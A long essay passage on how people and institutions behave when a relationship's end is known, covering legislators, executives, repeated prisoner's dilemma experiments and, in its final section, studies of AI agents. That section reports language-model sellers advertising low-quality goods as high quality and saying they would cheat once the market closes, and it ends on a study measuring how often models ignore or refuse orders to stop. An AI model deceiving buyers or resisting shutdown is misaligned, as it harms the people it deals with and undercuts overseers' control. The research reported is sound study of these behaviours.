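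Argentine legislators with longer terms worked harder. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary by a research network that specializes in randomized trials, reports that four-year members of the lower house attended 82% of floor sessions, against 80% for two-year members, and 57% of committee sessions, against 51%. About twice as many of their bills became law. Senators with longer terms introduced 49% more bills than those with shorter terms. The House draw was a single choice between two groups, so a chance difference between the groups could have produced the gap, but their recorded characteristics were similar and the Senate also showed more effort from members with longer terms.

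A simple theory of accountability predicts the opposite. If politicians work only because voters might remove them, those who face voters sooner should work harder. All these legislators could run again, so a short term brought the next election closer but did not by itself make that term their last.

Dal Bó and Rossi (2008), in *Term Length and Political Performance*, an earlier version of the study, explain the result by treating legislative work as an investment. A bill took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of the members won re-election. Suppose a member counts the effort of drafting a law as a loss of 15, and the law passes after a year and then brings her a benefit of 6 for every year she is in office. With a two-year term and a one-in-four chance of four more years, she can expect 6 from her remaining year and a quarter of 24 from the possible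 next term. The total is 12, so she doesn't draft the law. With a four-year term she can expect 18 plus 6, or 24, so she drafts it. The longer term motivates her without any threat because it lets her collect more of the benefit of her work, just as extra years let the pumping-station operator recover the cost of a repair.

If this is right, members who are sure of re-election should care less about the length of term they draw, since they will still be in office to benefit from their work. Dal Bó and Rossi found that term length made less difference on most measures for members in the upper half of their party's list, who were safer.

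The gap does not seem to come from two-year members being busy campaigning. It did not consistently widen in the second year, when the election was close, or for members from distant provinces, who had to travel further to campaign. Senators with six-year terms also introduced 81% more bills than those with four-year terms during their first two years, when neither group had an election coming up.

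Athletes, by contrast, seem to try harder when a decision on their next contract is near. The two findings are compatible because a basket counts as soon as it is scored, so a player loses little by saving his effort for the season that teams will look at. A legislator who waits until her last year may leave office before her bill passes.

### State senators in the United States

American evidence is more mixed. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where every state senate seat comes up for election after the state redraws its districts, and lots decide who serves two years and who serves four. She too compared both groups during the first two years:

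| State and session | Votes missed, two-year terms | Votes missed, four-year terms | Bills, two-year terms | Bills, four-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1993 and 1995 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 50.2 | 50.7 |
| Texas, 2003 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 60.1 | 76.9 |
| Arkansas, 2003 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 20.6 | 30.7 |
| Illinois, 2003 | 11.1% | 10.7% | 80.0 | 67.6 |

The differences in missed votes in Texas and in bills in Arkansas are statistically significant, and the difference in bills in Texas in 2003 is marginally significant. The other differences could be due to chance. Shorter terms did not bring senators' voting closer to their districts' views in any state. With only 31 senators in Texas and 35 in Arkansas, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

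Titiunik suggests that Illinois differs because its senate meets every year and its members have more staff, so they can more easily both legislate and campaign. The Arkansas and Texas senates met for only a few months every other year. Campaigning may therefore explain more in these states than in Argentina, though the sessions were held long before the election.

The 1993 session of the Texas Senate comes closest to showing how people respond when they learn their term will be shorter. Senators began work in January but did not draw lots for two-year or four-year terms until 25 March. Those who drew two-year terms missed 2.1% of votes before the draw and 4.5% after it, while the rate for those who drew four-year terms barely changed, from 2.6% to 2.7%.

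The investment explanation fits this result less well than it fits the Argentine bills, because a vote takes little preparation. Senators who would face voters sooner may have been avoiding awkward votes or may have started campaigning at once. The change also comes from only 15 people. But it appeared after the senators learned when they would next face voters, and a difference in character between the two groups would have shown up before then.

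### Hiding the date

An owner who wants good conduct until the end could simply refuse to say when the end will be. She might keep a shop's closing date from the staff, or keep the right to end a contract at any time. For the pumping station, where a repair costs 100 and yields 30 a year for five years, the result depends on what the operator believes about his contract:

| What the operator believes | What he expects to recover | His choice |
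|---|---|---|
| Two years left for certain | 60 | Skip the repair |
| 70% chance each year of another year | 83 | Skip the repair |
| 80% chance each year of another year | 101 | Make the repair |
| Five years or more for certain | 150 | Make the repair |

Suppose a station's operator has two years left but doesn't know it, and thinks his contract has an 80% chance of continuing each year. He makes a repair that he would skip if he knew the date, and the next operator benefits. But if the owner plans to scrap the station in two years, the operator spends 100 on a repair that returns 60. Hiding the date prevents opportunism, but it also prevents an orderly wind-down.

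Secrecy can also do harm in the early years. An operator with ten years ahead of him would recover the whole 150 from a repair, but he skips it if the owner's silence leads him to put the chance of another year at 70%. The Argentine lottery suggests that this happens in practice, since the legislators who could count on more time did more work. Secrecy is therefore a poor choice for work that brings benefits slowly, such as roofs, research and laws. It does less damage where the benefit is immediate, as with a clean bathroom.

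Handover suffers as well, since replacing an operator or taking back a road can require years of preparation. An owner can do some of this quietly, but she can't ask the outgoing company to train its successor or agree on a list of repairs without revealing that it is leaving. Staff who don't know that their shop is closing may turn down other jobs or take on a mortgage, which puts them in the position of the player who earns 27.

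An unannounced closure changes what the remaining staff expect. Suppose that the owner of three shops closes one without warning, and the staff of the other two lower their estimate of the chance of another year from 90% to 40%. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the condition for cooperation then fails in shops that she never meant to close. Secrets also leak, often to some of the staff before the rest, and those who hear first can take advantage of the others.

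Dal Bó's results only weakly support keeping an end date secret, because the players in his experiment knew the odds and watched the die. Normann and Wallace tested an end that players did not know, and average cooperation was not significantly higher than with a known one. Dal Bó objects to such designs because the experimenter can't tell when players expect the game to stop. An owner who hides a closing date has the same problem, since her staff will make their own guesses about it.

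Some politicians' end dates are only partly known. Titiunik points out that many parliaments have a maximum term but can face an election earlier, and she suspects that their members respond less closely to the length of the term than American legislators do. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011, which made election dates more predictable, should then have strengthened the response, though this is only a prediction. Nobody seems to have compared departing workers or contractors who knew their last day with similar ones who didn't.

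An owner who has to close a shop can probably do better by announcing the date and paying a bonus to staff who are still doing good work on the last day. The bonus gives them something to lose in the final week, and the notice gives them time to find other jobs.

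## Why people defect less than backward induction predicts

Most people who know when the last round will be keep cooperating until much closer to it than backward induction predicts. If they reasoned backward from that round, they would stop as soon as they learned when it was. The same happens in laboratories, where players know the exact number of rounds and have no pension or reputation to protect, so stakes that outlast the last round can't be the whole explanation.

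### How late cooperation breaks down

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the choices of 340 people in five earlier experiments. They then ran their own experiment, in which students played 20 or 30 games of a fixed, known length, each with a randomly chosen partner.

In three of the earlier experiments, each game lasted ten rounds. When people played for the first time, the first defection came on average between rounds 1.5 and 4.6, depending on the experiment. By their last game, it came between rounds 5.5 and 7.4. Experience seemed to make them more cooperative, the opposite of what backward induction suggests. Other researchers, however, had found that defection moved earlier with experience.

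Embrey and colleagues attribute the conflict to two kinds of learning that happen at once. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round as long as the partner does too, and defecting from then on. This removes many early defections. But a player who expects her partner to defect in round seven does best to defect in round six, so the chosen round slowly moves earlier.

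Both changes appear in the most cooperative of their four games, which lasted eight rounds. The share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Between games 1 to 15 and games 16 to 30, cooperation rose from 80% to 88% in the first round and fell from 9% to 3% in the last round. Among pairs with no defection in the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

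Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and used it to simulate 1,000 games. By the end of the simulation of the eight-round game above, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in round one, but only 20% did in round four and 9% in round five. In their other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. These results are extrapolated from 20 or 30 games, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

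### A partner who might be committed

Cooperating can make sense in a game with a known end if the partner might be someone who cooperates until the other player defects.

Suppose ten rounds remain and the lamp seller expects her partner to cooperate in this one. A committed partner will keep cooperating until she defects, and then defect for good. Any other partner will defect from the next round on. If she defects now, she gets 5 and then 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 14. If she plans to cooperate until the last round and defect only then, she gets 3 in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last, or 32, if her partner is committed. With any other partner, she gets 3 now, 0 in the next round and 1 in each of the last eight, when both defect, or 11.

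Let q be the chance that he is committed. Waiting is at least as good as defecting now when

32q + 11(1 − q) ≥ 14

which gives q ≥ 3/21, or one seventh. The chance has to be higher when fewer rounds remain:

| Rounds left | Wait, committed partner | Wait, other partner | Defect now | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 11 | 14 | 1/7 (14%) |
| 5 | 17 | 6 | 9 | 3/11 (27%) |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 3/7 (43%) |
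| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1/2 (50%) |

The seller risks at most 3 points by waiting, however long the game is, while her possible gain grows with every remaining round.

The example simply assumes when an uncommitted partner will defect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what he would do if he were rational and knew that she had doubts about him. In their main model, she thinks there is a small chance that he can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Applied to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument goes like this:

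1. If he ever does something a tit-for-tat player would not do, she knows he is an ordinary rational player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
2. So if he defects after she has cooperated, he gets at most 5 in that round and 1 in every later round.
3. She can test him cheaply by cooperating until he defects and then defecting for good. The test costs her at most 1 point compared with mutual defection. If he is a tit-for-tat player, it earns her 2 points more in every round.
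4. If he imitates a tit-for-tat player, his total always stays within 5 points of hers. Imitation therefore pays him more as the number of remaining rounds grows.
5. His gain from defecting first stays the same, so he imitates whenever enough rounds remain.

With these payoffs, "enough" means more than 6/q + 2 rounds. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he plays tit-for-tat, he imitates it as long as more than 62 rounds remain, regardless of the game's length. In a game of 1,000 rounds, he would behave like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 938. Kreps and colleagues also show that the total number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game.

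They admit that these limits are loose. In one of their examples, the formula allows defection during the last ten rounds even if a player is certain that her partner plays tit-for-tat, although she should then defect only in the last one. The formula therefore can't predict in which round real people will defect.

The end of the game is also harsher than the table suggests, because a rational partner has no reason to cooperate in round nine. He knows that she will defect in round ten whatever he does. If she expects this, cooperating with a rational partner in round nine loses her 1 point instead of 2, so she needs only a one-third chance that he is committed to justify cooperating.

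She doesn't have to be in doubt herself. Suppose she knows he is an ordinary rational player, but he isn't sure she knows. He will keep imitating in the hope of fooling her, and she will play along because she earns more that way.

Whether cooperation is possible depends on the kind of doubt, though. If she suspects only that he prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, and he has no doubts about her, both defect in every round. Even if he does have that preference, he defects in the last round because he knows she will, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. If each suspects the other of having that preference, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

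### How well the evidence fits

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested this model directly in a laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well. Players also seem to have the beliefs the model requires. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were mostly accurate, though players differed a good deal in which strategies they believed their partners were using.

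Committed cooperators seem to be common. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, as in shorter experiments, but this stopped after about a week. Around 40% of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, although this cost them money. That is far above the one seventh needed with ten rounds left. According to Decision Science News, the players as a group earned 84% of the maximum possible, and cooperation collapsed in simulations with too few of these cooperators.

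In the simulations by Embrey and colleagues, removing the most cooperative students sped up the collapse only a little. The two results may differ because of the participants. Mao and colleagues recruited theirs online for a month of play, and people willing to sign up for that may be more patient than students who come in for an hour and a half.

The model by Kreps and colleagues takes the chance of meeting a committed partner as given. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, uses an evolutionary model to explain how such partners could arise.

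### Fairness and limited foresight

Some people may cooperate because they would feel guilty about cheating a partner who has treated them well. If guilt were the main reason people cooperate, they would also cooperate in the last round. About one in ten do, similar to the share in Dal Bó's single-round games, but with experience the share fell to 3% or 4% in all four of Embrey and colleagues' games. Embrey and colleagues also cite two experiments designed to separate fairness from strategy, and both found that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons.

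Some cooperation that looks like fairness may be a habit or a mistake. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play against robots, and some players still had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Concern for the partner can't have been the reason, because robots can't suffer from being cheated. The games had no fixed end, so the result is only weak evidence about last rounds.

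Fairness matters even if only a minority of players act on it. When 40% refuse to defect first, the rest have a selfish reason to wait before defecting.

Another common explanation is that people can't think far enough ahead. Working back from round ten takes ten steps, and somebody who manages only two or three will see no reason to defect until the last few rounds. This would explain why people cooperate more in longer games. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, and Embrey and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two explanations.

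For each of their games, they calculated how likely a partner must be to cooperate until crossed, rather than defect from the start, for cooperation to be worth trying. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten rounds, the answer is only 1 in 17. It is lower than one seventh because a partner who defects at once gives the seller nothing to exploit in the first round. They then chose payoffs so that a four-round game and an eight-round game would need the same chance:

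| Game | Chance needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, strong temptation | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 rounds, strong temptation | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 4 rounds, weak temptation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 8 rounds, weak temptation | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Over all the games together, first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the eight-round game with strong temptation and the four-round game with weak temptation. If cooperation depended on the number of steps of backward induction, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. This is the best evidence against limited foresight as the main cause of early cooperation. It is less informative about the last few rounds, where people do seem to learn one step at a time.

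### Small gains and fixed rules

In 1980 the economist Roy Radner suggested that players may be content to come close to the best possible result. In the ten-round game, defecting only in the last round gains a player 2 points, or 0.2 a round. In a game of 100 rounds, the same gain is only 0.02 a round. A player who ignores gains that small will cooperate to the end.

Embrey and colleagues found some support for this in their most cooperative game. Near the end of the experiment, the best plan was to start defecting in round five or six. Many players waited longer but lost little by it. In the eight-round game with strong temptation, the best plan was to defect from the start, and by the end of the experiment this was the most common choice.

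Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, supposes instead that people choose one rule and apply it in every round. A player decides how strictly to follow the rule "cooperate until somebody defects", but she can't be strict in nine rounds and lax in the tenth. If she allows herself an occasional lapse, it is about as likely to come in round one as in round ten. On average 4.5 rounds follow it, and each costs her 2 points, so she loses 9 points to gain 2. With H rounds, full cooperation is an equilibrium if and only if

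(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R)

With the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the left side is 2(H − 1) and the right side is 4, so the condition holds for three or more rounds.

The result depends on forbidding a special rule for the last round. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, made a similar point about Axelrod's simulation, in which cooperation did well partly because the available strategies were restricted. When Nachbar lifted the restriction, cooperation could still do well for long periods, but defectors eventually eliminated it.

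People may well run parts of their lives by such rules. A shopkeeper who has packed lamps carefully for twenty years probably doesn't reconsider how carefully to pack them on her last day of work. Players in laboratory games clearly do reconsider, because nearly all of them end up playing the last round differently.

### What people can still lose after a career ends

Outside the laboratory, people usually still have something to gain or lose after a job ends. Retired chief executives, for example, often join company boards, which pay well and carry prestige. Brickley, Coles and Linck (1998), in *What Happens to CEOs After They Retire?*, found that executives who had performed well were more likely to get these seats. Staying on their own company's board depended mainly on stock returns, while seats on other boards depended more on accounting profit.

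The University of Rochester's *Lure of Board Service Can Positively Impact Performance of Soon-to-Retire CEOs* (1997) gives figures from an early draft. Of 277 departing executives, 139 stayed on their own company's board. In their last years in office, their companies' stock returns were 10.7 percentage points a year higher than those of the other executives' companies. Seats on other companies' boards paid about $44,000 a year each. One retired head of Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing sat on the boards of nine large companies and received roughly $598,000 in one year.

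These figures show that boards reward good results, but not that the reward makes executives try harder, since able executives would have produced better results anyway. A board seat that depends on the share price could also encourage the rosy forecasts that some executives issue in their final year.

Board seats for retired executives have become more common but less tied to performance. Lee (2007), in *What's happened over the past 10 years to the selection of retired CEOs …*, used the same data and added 250 executives who left between 1998 and 2002. Two years after leaving, 75% of the earlier group held at least one seat, compared with 94% of the later group. The university's release puts the earlier figure at nearly 90%, but Lee worked from the final data. Accounting profit no longer helped executives in the later group win seats on other boards, and in the earlier group it had mattered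 mostly for the 27 executives with four or more outside seats. Stock returns still predicted who stayed on their own board, and more strongly than before. An executive who wants to stay on her own board therefore has a good reason to look after the share price in her last years, while one who hopes for outside seats may get them regardless of performance.

A pension can discourage or encourage opportunism before retirement. If the company pays it out of later income, a retired executive loses money when the company fails, so she has a reason to leave the company financially sound. If the pension depends on profit in her last years, she has a reason to inflate that profit, as the retiring executives in Kalyta's study did.

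Legal penalties can also apply after the last day. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, explain that courts usually make a party who breaks a contract pay for the harm to the other side, which can cancel the gain. In the earlier example, the seller saves 40 by sending the scratched lamp and the buyer loses 60. If she thinks she would have to pay him the 60 in at least two cases out of three, she can't expect to gain by sending the scratched one. This works only if a judge can verify what happened. Fahn and colleagues give the example of a guard whose employer sees him asleep at work but can't prove it to anyone else. The employer can dismiss him, but that threat doesn't deter a guard who is about to leave anyway.

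Pride in one's work is harder to measure. *The career-horizon problem in capital investments for lone-founder and long-tenure acquirer CEOs* (Silberzahn and Arrègle, 2019) studies S&P 1500 companies from 1999 to 2010. The results support their argument that lone founders and long-serving executives who had grown their companies by acquisition identify closely with the business, and that this changes how they invest as retirement approaches. But founders also tend to own a lot of stock, so pride may not be the reason. Some people have nothing to gain by changing their conduct, which may be why state legislators' votes hardly changed in their final terms.

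A successor who inspects the accounts or the equipment can expose neglect, which matters if the person who left still has a reputation or a pension at risk. Some outgoing executives can influence that inspection. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, point out that many remain for a while as chair of the board, where they help supervise the successor, the person most likely to find their mistakes. No study seems to have tested whether people behave better in their last months because they expect a careful successor.

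### Higher stakes and more experience

The explanations for cooperation inside the game make different predictions about what happens when payoffs grow or players gain experience:

| Explanation | If every payoff is ten times larger | If players gain experience |
|---|---|---|
| The partner might be committed | No change | Depends on how many committed partners they meet |
| Fairness | Less cooperation, if enough money outweighs a bad conscience | Little change |
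| Limited foresight | Earlier defection, because careful thought pays more | Earlier defection |
| Gains too small to bother with | Earlier defection, if "small" means a fixed sum of money | Little change |
| One rule for every round | No change | No change |

The single rule predicts cooperation even in the last round, but nearly everyone in Embrey and colleagues' experiment had stopped cooperating in that round by their 30th game. The rule may still describe someone who is closing her only shop and has never thought about how to act in a last round.

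The small-gains explanation would probably fail first if stakes rose and players stayed inexperienced. The students earned between $12 and $35 for about an hour and a half, so a mistake in one round cost them very little. A chief executive who can raise the share price just before selling may gain millions, and she is unlikely to ignore that gain even if it is a small part of her career earnings.

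The possibility that a partner is committed should weaken least as a reason to cooperate. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the probability of a committed partner needed to justify cooperating at one seventh. A large temptation in one round raises it. If a single order offered the seller 9 points instead of 5 with ten rounds left, the required probability would be one third. This reason would also weaken if players learned from experience that committed partners were rare.

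Most people retire or close a business only once or twice, so they have little chance to learn when they would gain from defecting. Companies can have far more practice. An investor who owns dozens of PFI contracts can learn from each handback which repairs councils fail to check.

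## How AI agents behave when told the end is near

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to choose one action after another. People already use such agents to buy goods and write software. Experimenters can tell an agent exactly how many rounds remain and run thousands of games cheaply, so it is easy to study how agents behave in the final rounds. It is harder to know what the agents are trying to achieve, because they have no pension or career, and they pursue points in a game only as far as their training or instructions lead them to.

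### The last of ten rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games are about cooperation, and four of those are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including one with the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the rules, the full history, the total number of rounds and the current round number. It labelled the choices with neutral letters so that a model couldn't just pick the one called "cooperate".

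Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed programs. Some of these always cooperate or always defect, one plays tit-for-tat, and another chooses at random. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, also played against other language models. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the ten-round cooperation games:

| Model | Company | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
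| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

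In the studies that Affonso cites, people cooperate in roughly 10% to 20% of final rounds, so some of the models cooperate more often than people do and others less often.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round nine and in none in round ten. This is the lamp seller's plan from the ten-round game, which earns 32 points against a tit-for-tat player, the highest possible score. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same, cooperating in 32 of its 68 games in round nine and in one in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so its defection at the end is not horizon opportunism.

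Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in one more game in round ten than in round nine. Its cooperation rate fell from 100% to 57% over the whole game, but most of that fall was probably a response to its opponents' defections rather than to the approaching end. Over all rounds, the model cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If those rates held in round ten, which is plausible because the overall rate barely changed between the last two rounds, about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, and the model cooperated with more than nine in ten of them. On this reading, the 57% mostly reflects how many of the opposing programs were still cooperating, and is weak evidence of how the model treats a partner who has cooperated to the end.

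### Why some models cooperate in the last round

Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models treat cooperation as something worth doing for its own sake. They mention fairness more often than other models do in the text they write before choosing. Opus 4.6 uses the word 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. But this text is weak evidence of what produced the choice.

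A model that copies its opponent's last move would also show no drop in cooperation in round ten, and training texts presumably describe tit-for-tat many times. Affonso concedes another possibility, that these models are not inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The example prompt also lists the payoffs without asking the model to earn as many points as it can, so a model could treat the game as a test of good behavior without misunderstanding its instructions.

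Raising the temptation in the last round alone could help separate these explanations. The larger payoff would not change the behavior of a model that only copies, but a model that weighs fairness against points might defect if the payoff were large enough. Affonso varied the temptation, with a lone defector earning 4, 5, 6 or 7 points, but the round-by-round figures pool all the games.

Another problem with pooling the ten games is that one of them, about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, has no single best choice, so backward induction doesn't predict defection in its last round. The samples are also smaller than the headline total suggests, because each of the nine capable models played each game against each program only once. Affonso's notes give 7 to 20 games per model, but they are probably wrong, since the sample sizes in the paper's table run from 56 to 616 and add up to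 exactly the 7,668 games in the analysis.

The direction of the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 is still reliable, because a fall from 33 games to none is too large to be due to chance.

These results may not hold for newer models. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the final-round rate rose from 32% to 59%. OpenAI's small models moved the other way, with GPT-4o Mini cooperating in about 50% of choices over all rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48%. Companies have released newer models since Affonso's study in April 2026, and these figures give no basis for predicting how those models behave in a last round.

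### Fixed and open-ended games

All of Affonso's games had a stated end, so they can't show whether the same model would cooperate more if the end were uncertain. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, tested this by running Pedro Dal Bó's laboratory experiment on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They kept his payoffs and, like him, compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length.

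Like Dal Bó's students, the models cooperated more when they might meet again. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they weighed future payoffs, because his paper is well known and may be in their training data. A model could reproduce the finding just by having learned from that data that people cooperate more when a game ends at random.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that models apply such rules more rigidly than people do and adjust less when circumstances change. Part of the evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors games against two programs that each followed a simple pattern. People beat both on average. The models did better than people against one program but lost to the second by about six games in each match. They did not work out how to exploit the second program's pattern.

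Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes more exactly how models use information about the end. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. A player who cares only about their own tokens contributes nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier round.

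In the human experiment that Teo uses for comparison, average contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models. At every size, average contributions stayed flat or rose slightly as the game went on.

Teo then varied whether the prompt gave a known number of rounds or a stated chance of continuing. Only the largest model trained to follow instructions responded to the change, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, or 9% to 17% of the tokens it had, when the game had a chance of continuing. Smaller models contributed the same either way, as did models of every size without that training.

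When the prompt pointed out that a round was the last, even the largest model contributed its usual amount at every setting but one, and that exception did not recur. It behaved as if it had learned to be warier in short relationships but not to track when they would end. The people in Dal Bó's experiment, by contrast, cooperated less and less as a fixed end came closer.

The result is evidence that fairness doesn't fully explain the contributions, at least for this model. A player who contributed only out of fairness would have no reason to contribute less when they knew the number of rounds.

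Teo suggests that these results differ from the collapse Affonso found in other models because backward induction appears only in models more capable than the ones tested here. Capability may be part of the explanation, but it can't explain everything, because GPT-4.1 defects in the last round while Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer and more capable model, does not. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the differences in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation did, which points to how companies train their models. Teo's evidence comes from a working draft on one family of models, and its tests of behavior near the end used only some of the sizes and settings in the main experiment.

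### What sellers answered and what they sold

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, which is closer to real selling than an abstract game played for points. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all twenty, and the sellers' only instructed objective was to maximize total profit over ten rounds. The platform fixed the prices. Buyers learned a product's true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

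| What the seller makes and advertises | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

A seller can spend $18 a round on production, enough for four high-quality units or nine low-quality ones. Selling the four high-quality units earns her $16 and gives her buyers $16 of benefit. If she sells nine low-quality units as high quality, she earns $54 and the buyers lose $36. Cheating therefore gains her $38 and costs the buyers $52, so a seller who cheated only because the market was about to close would meet the cost condition for horizon opportunism.

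In every round, Lei and colleagues also questioned the sellers outside the game, without storing the exchange in the sellers' memory. One question asked each seller to imagine that the current round was the last, that the market would close immediately afterwards and that its reputation would be deleted. The seller could answer that it would switch to low quality to maximize profit, or that it would stay honest. All ten sellers gave the low-quality answer in every round of all five runs, for a total of 500 answers.

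Lei and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that every seller "plans to exploit" the end of the market. The question was hypothetical, offered only two choices, and named profit as the reason for switching. The instructions had already made profit the seller's sole objective, so any other answer would have contradicted them. The mention of a final round did affect the answers, since only 16% were yes when a similar question asked whether sellers would cheat while ratings were slow to appear. But answers to a hypothetical question don't show that the sellers planned to exploit a real final round.

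The sales record is a better guide than the sellers' answers. Sellers sold an average of 48 low-quality units in round one. From round two on, they sold 10 to 13 a round, and some of those were honestly labeled. If all ten sellers had acted on their answers in round ten and spent their full budgets, they would have sold 90 low-quality units. High-quality sales varied between 13 and 26 units a round.

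There are some signs of an end effect. Lei and colleagues report that quality eroded in late rounds, and in rounds eight to ten sellers wrote about deception more often in their reasoning before listing a falsely advertised product. But any effect on sales was far smaller than the answers suggested.

Reputation mattered little in this market at any time, so the market is a poor test of whether sellers cheat more near the end. The buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, whatever the seller's rating. A seller who understood this and cared only about profit would have cheated in every round, but only about 13% of sales were deceptive. (Another analysis in the same paper gives 26% of listings, and the two figures don't match.) The sellers may have believed the rules, which said that a better rating might attract more buyers. They may also have been more honest than their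 instructions required.

### Deposits that a seller can lose

In a second version of the market, a seller could stake a deposit on its claim. The deposit on a high-quality claim was $8. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller caught this way earns $8 from the sale, spends $2 on production and forfeits $8, so it loses $2.

If a buyer challenges a false claim with probability p, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the $4 from honest high quality when p is above one quarter. The seller forfeits the money in the same round, so the threat is as strong in round ten as in round one. A retention fund for school repairs works on the same principle.

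Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, or from 13% of sales to 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled and sellers' profits rose by about a third. High-quality sales stayed between 32 and 38 units a round, with no drop near the end.

The effect is large for five runs, but the sellers' incentives don't explain it. Deposits were optional, and every product sold whether or not it had one. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller set on profit would have listed its low-quality goods as high quality, left off the deposit and kept the $6. Perhaps the sellers expected buyers to avoid products without a deposit, or the longer set of rules, with its examples of penalties for misleading claims, made honest advertising more prominent in their reasoning. If the wording of the rules caused the effect, a deposit might have much less influence on an agent that notices it can opt out.

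Deposits also failed in one of three tests under pressure. After the sellers read a notice that competitors were cutting prices, they made 8.0 deceptive sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Orders to stop

In all these experiments the end comes whatever the agent does, whereas research on shutdown tests whether an agent will accept the end when somebody orders it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop at one of ten points in recordings of programming work, then had a model respond as if the work so far were its own. The six orders included a plain request to stop, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task and a warning that the budget had nearly run out. The recordings came from two standard sets of test problems and from real conversations between developers and an AI assistant.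 The study ran 63,000 tests across seven models.

The model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its operator. It could then stop, ask for a delay or refuse. Biyani and colleagues also counted it as non-compliant if it simply kept working. Across all models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of problems, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% on the real conversations.

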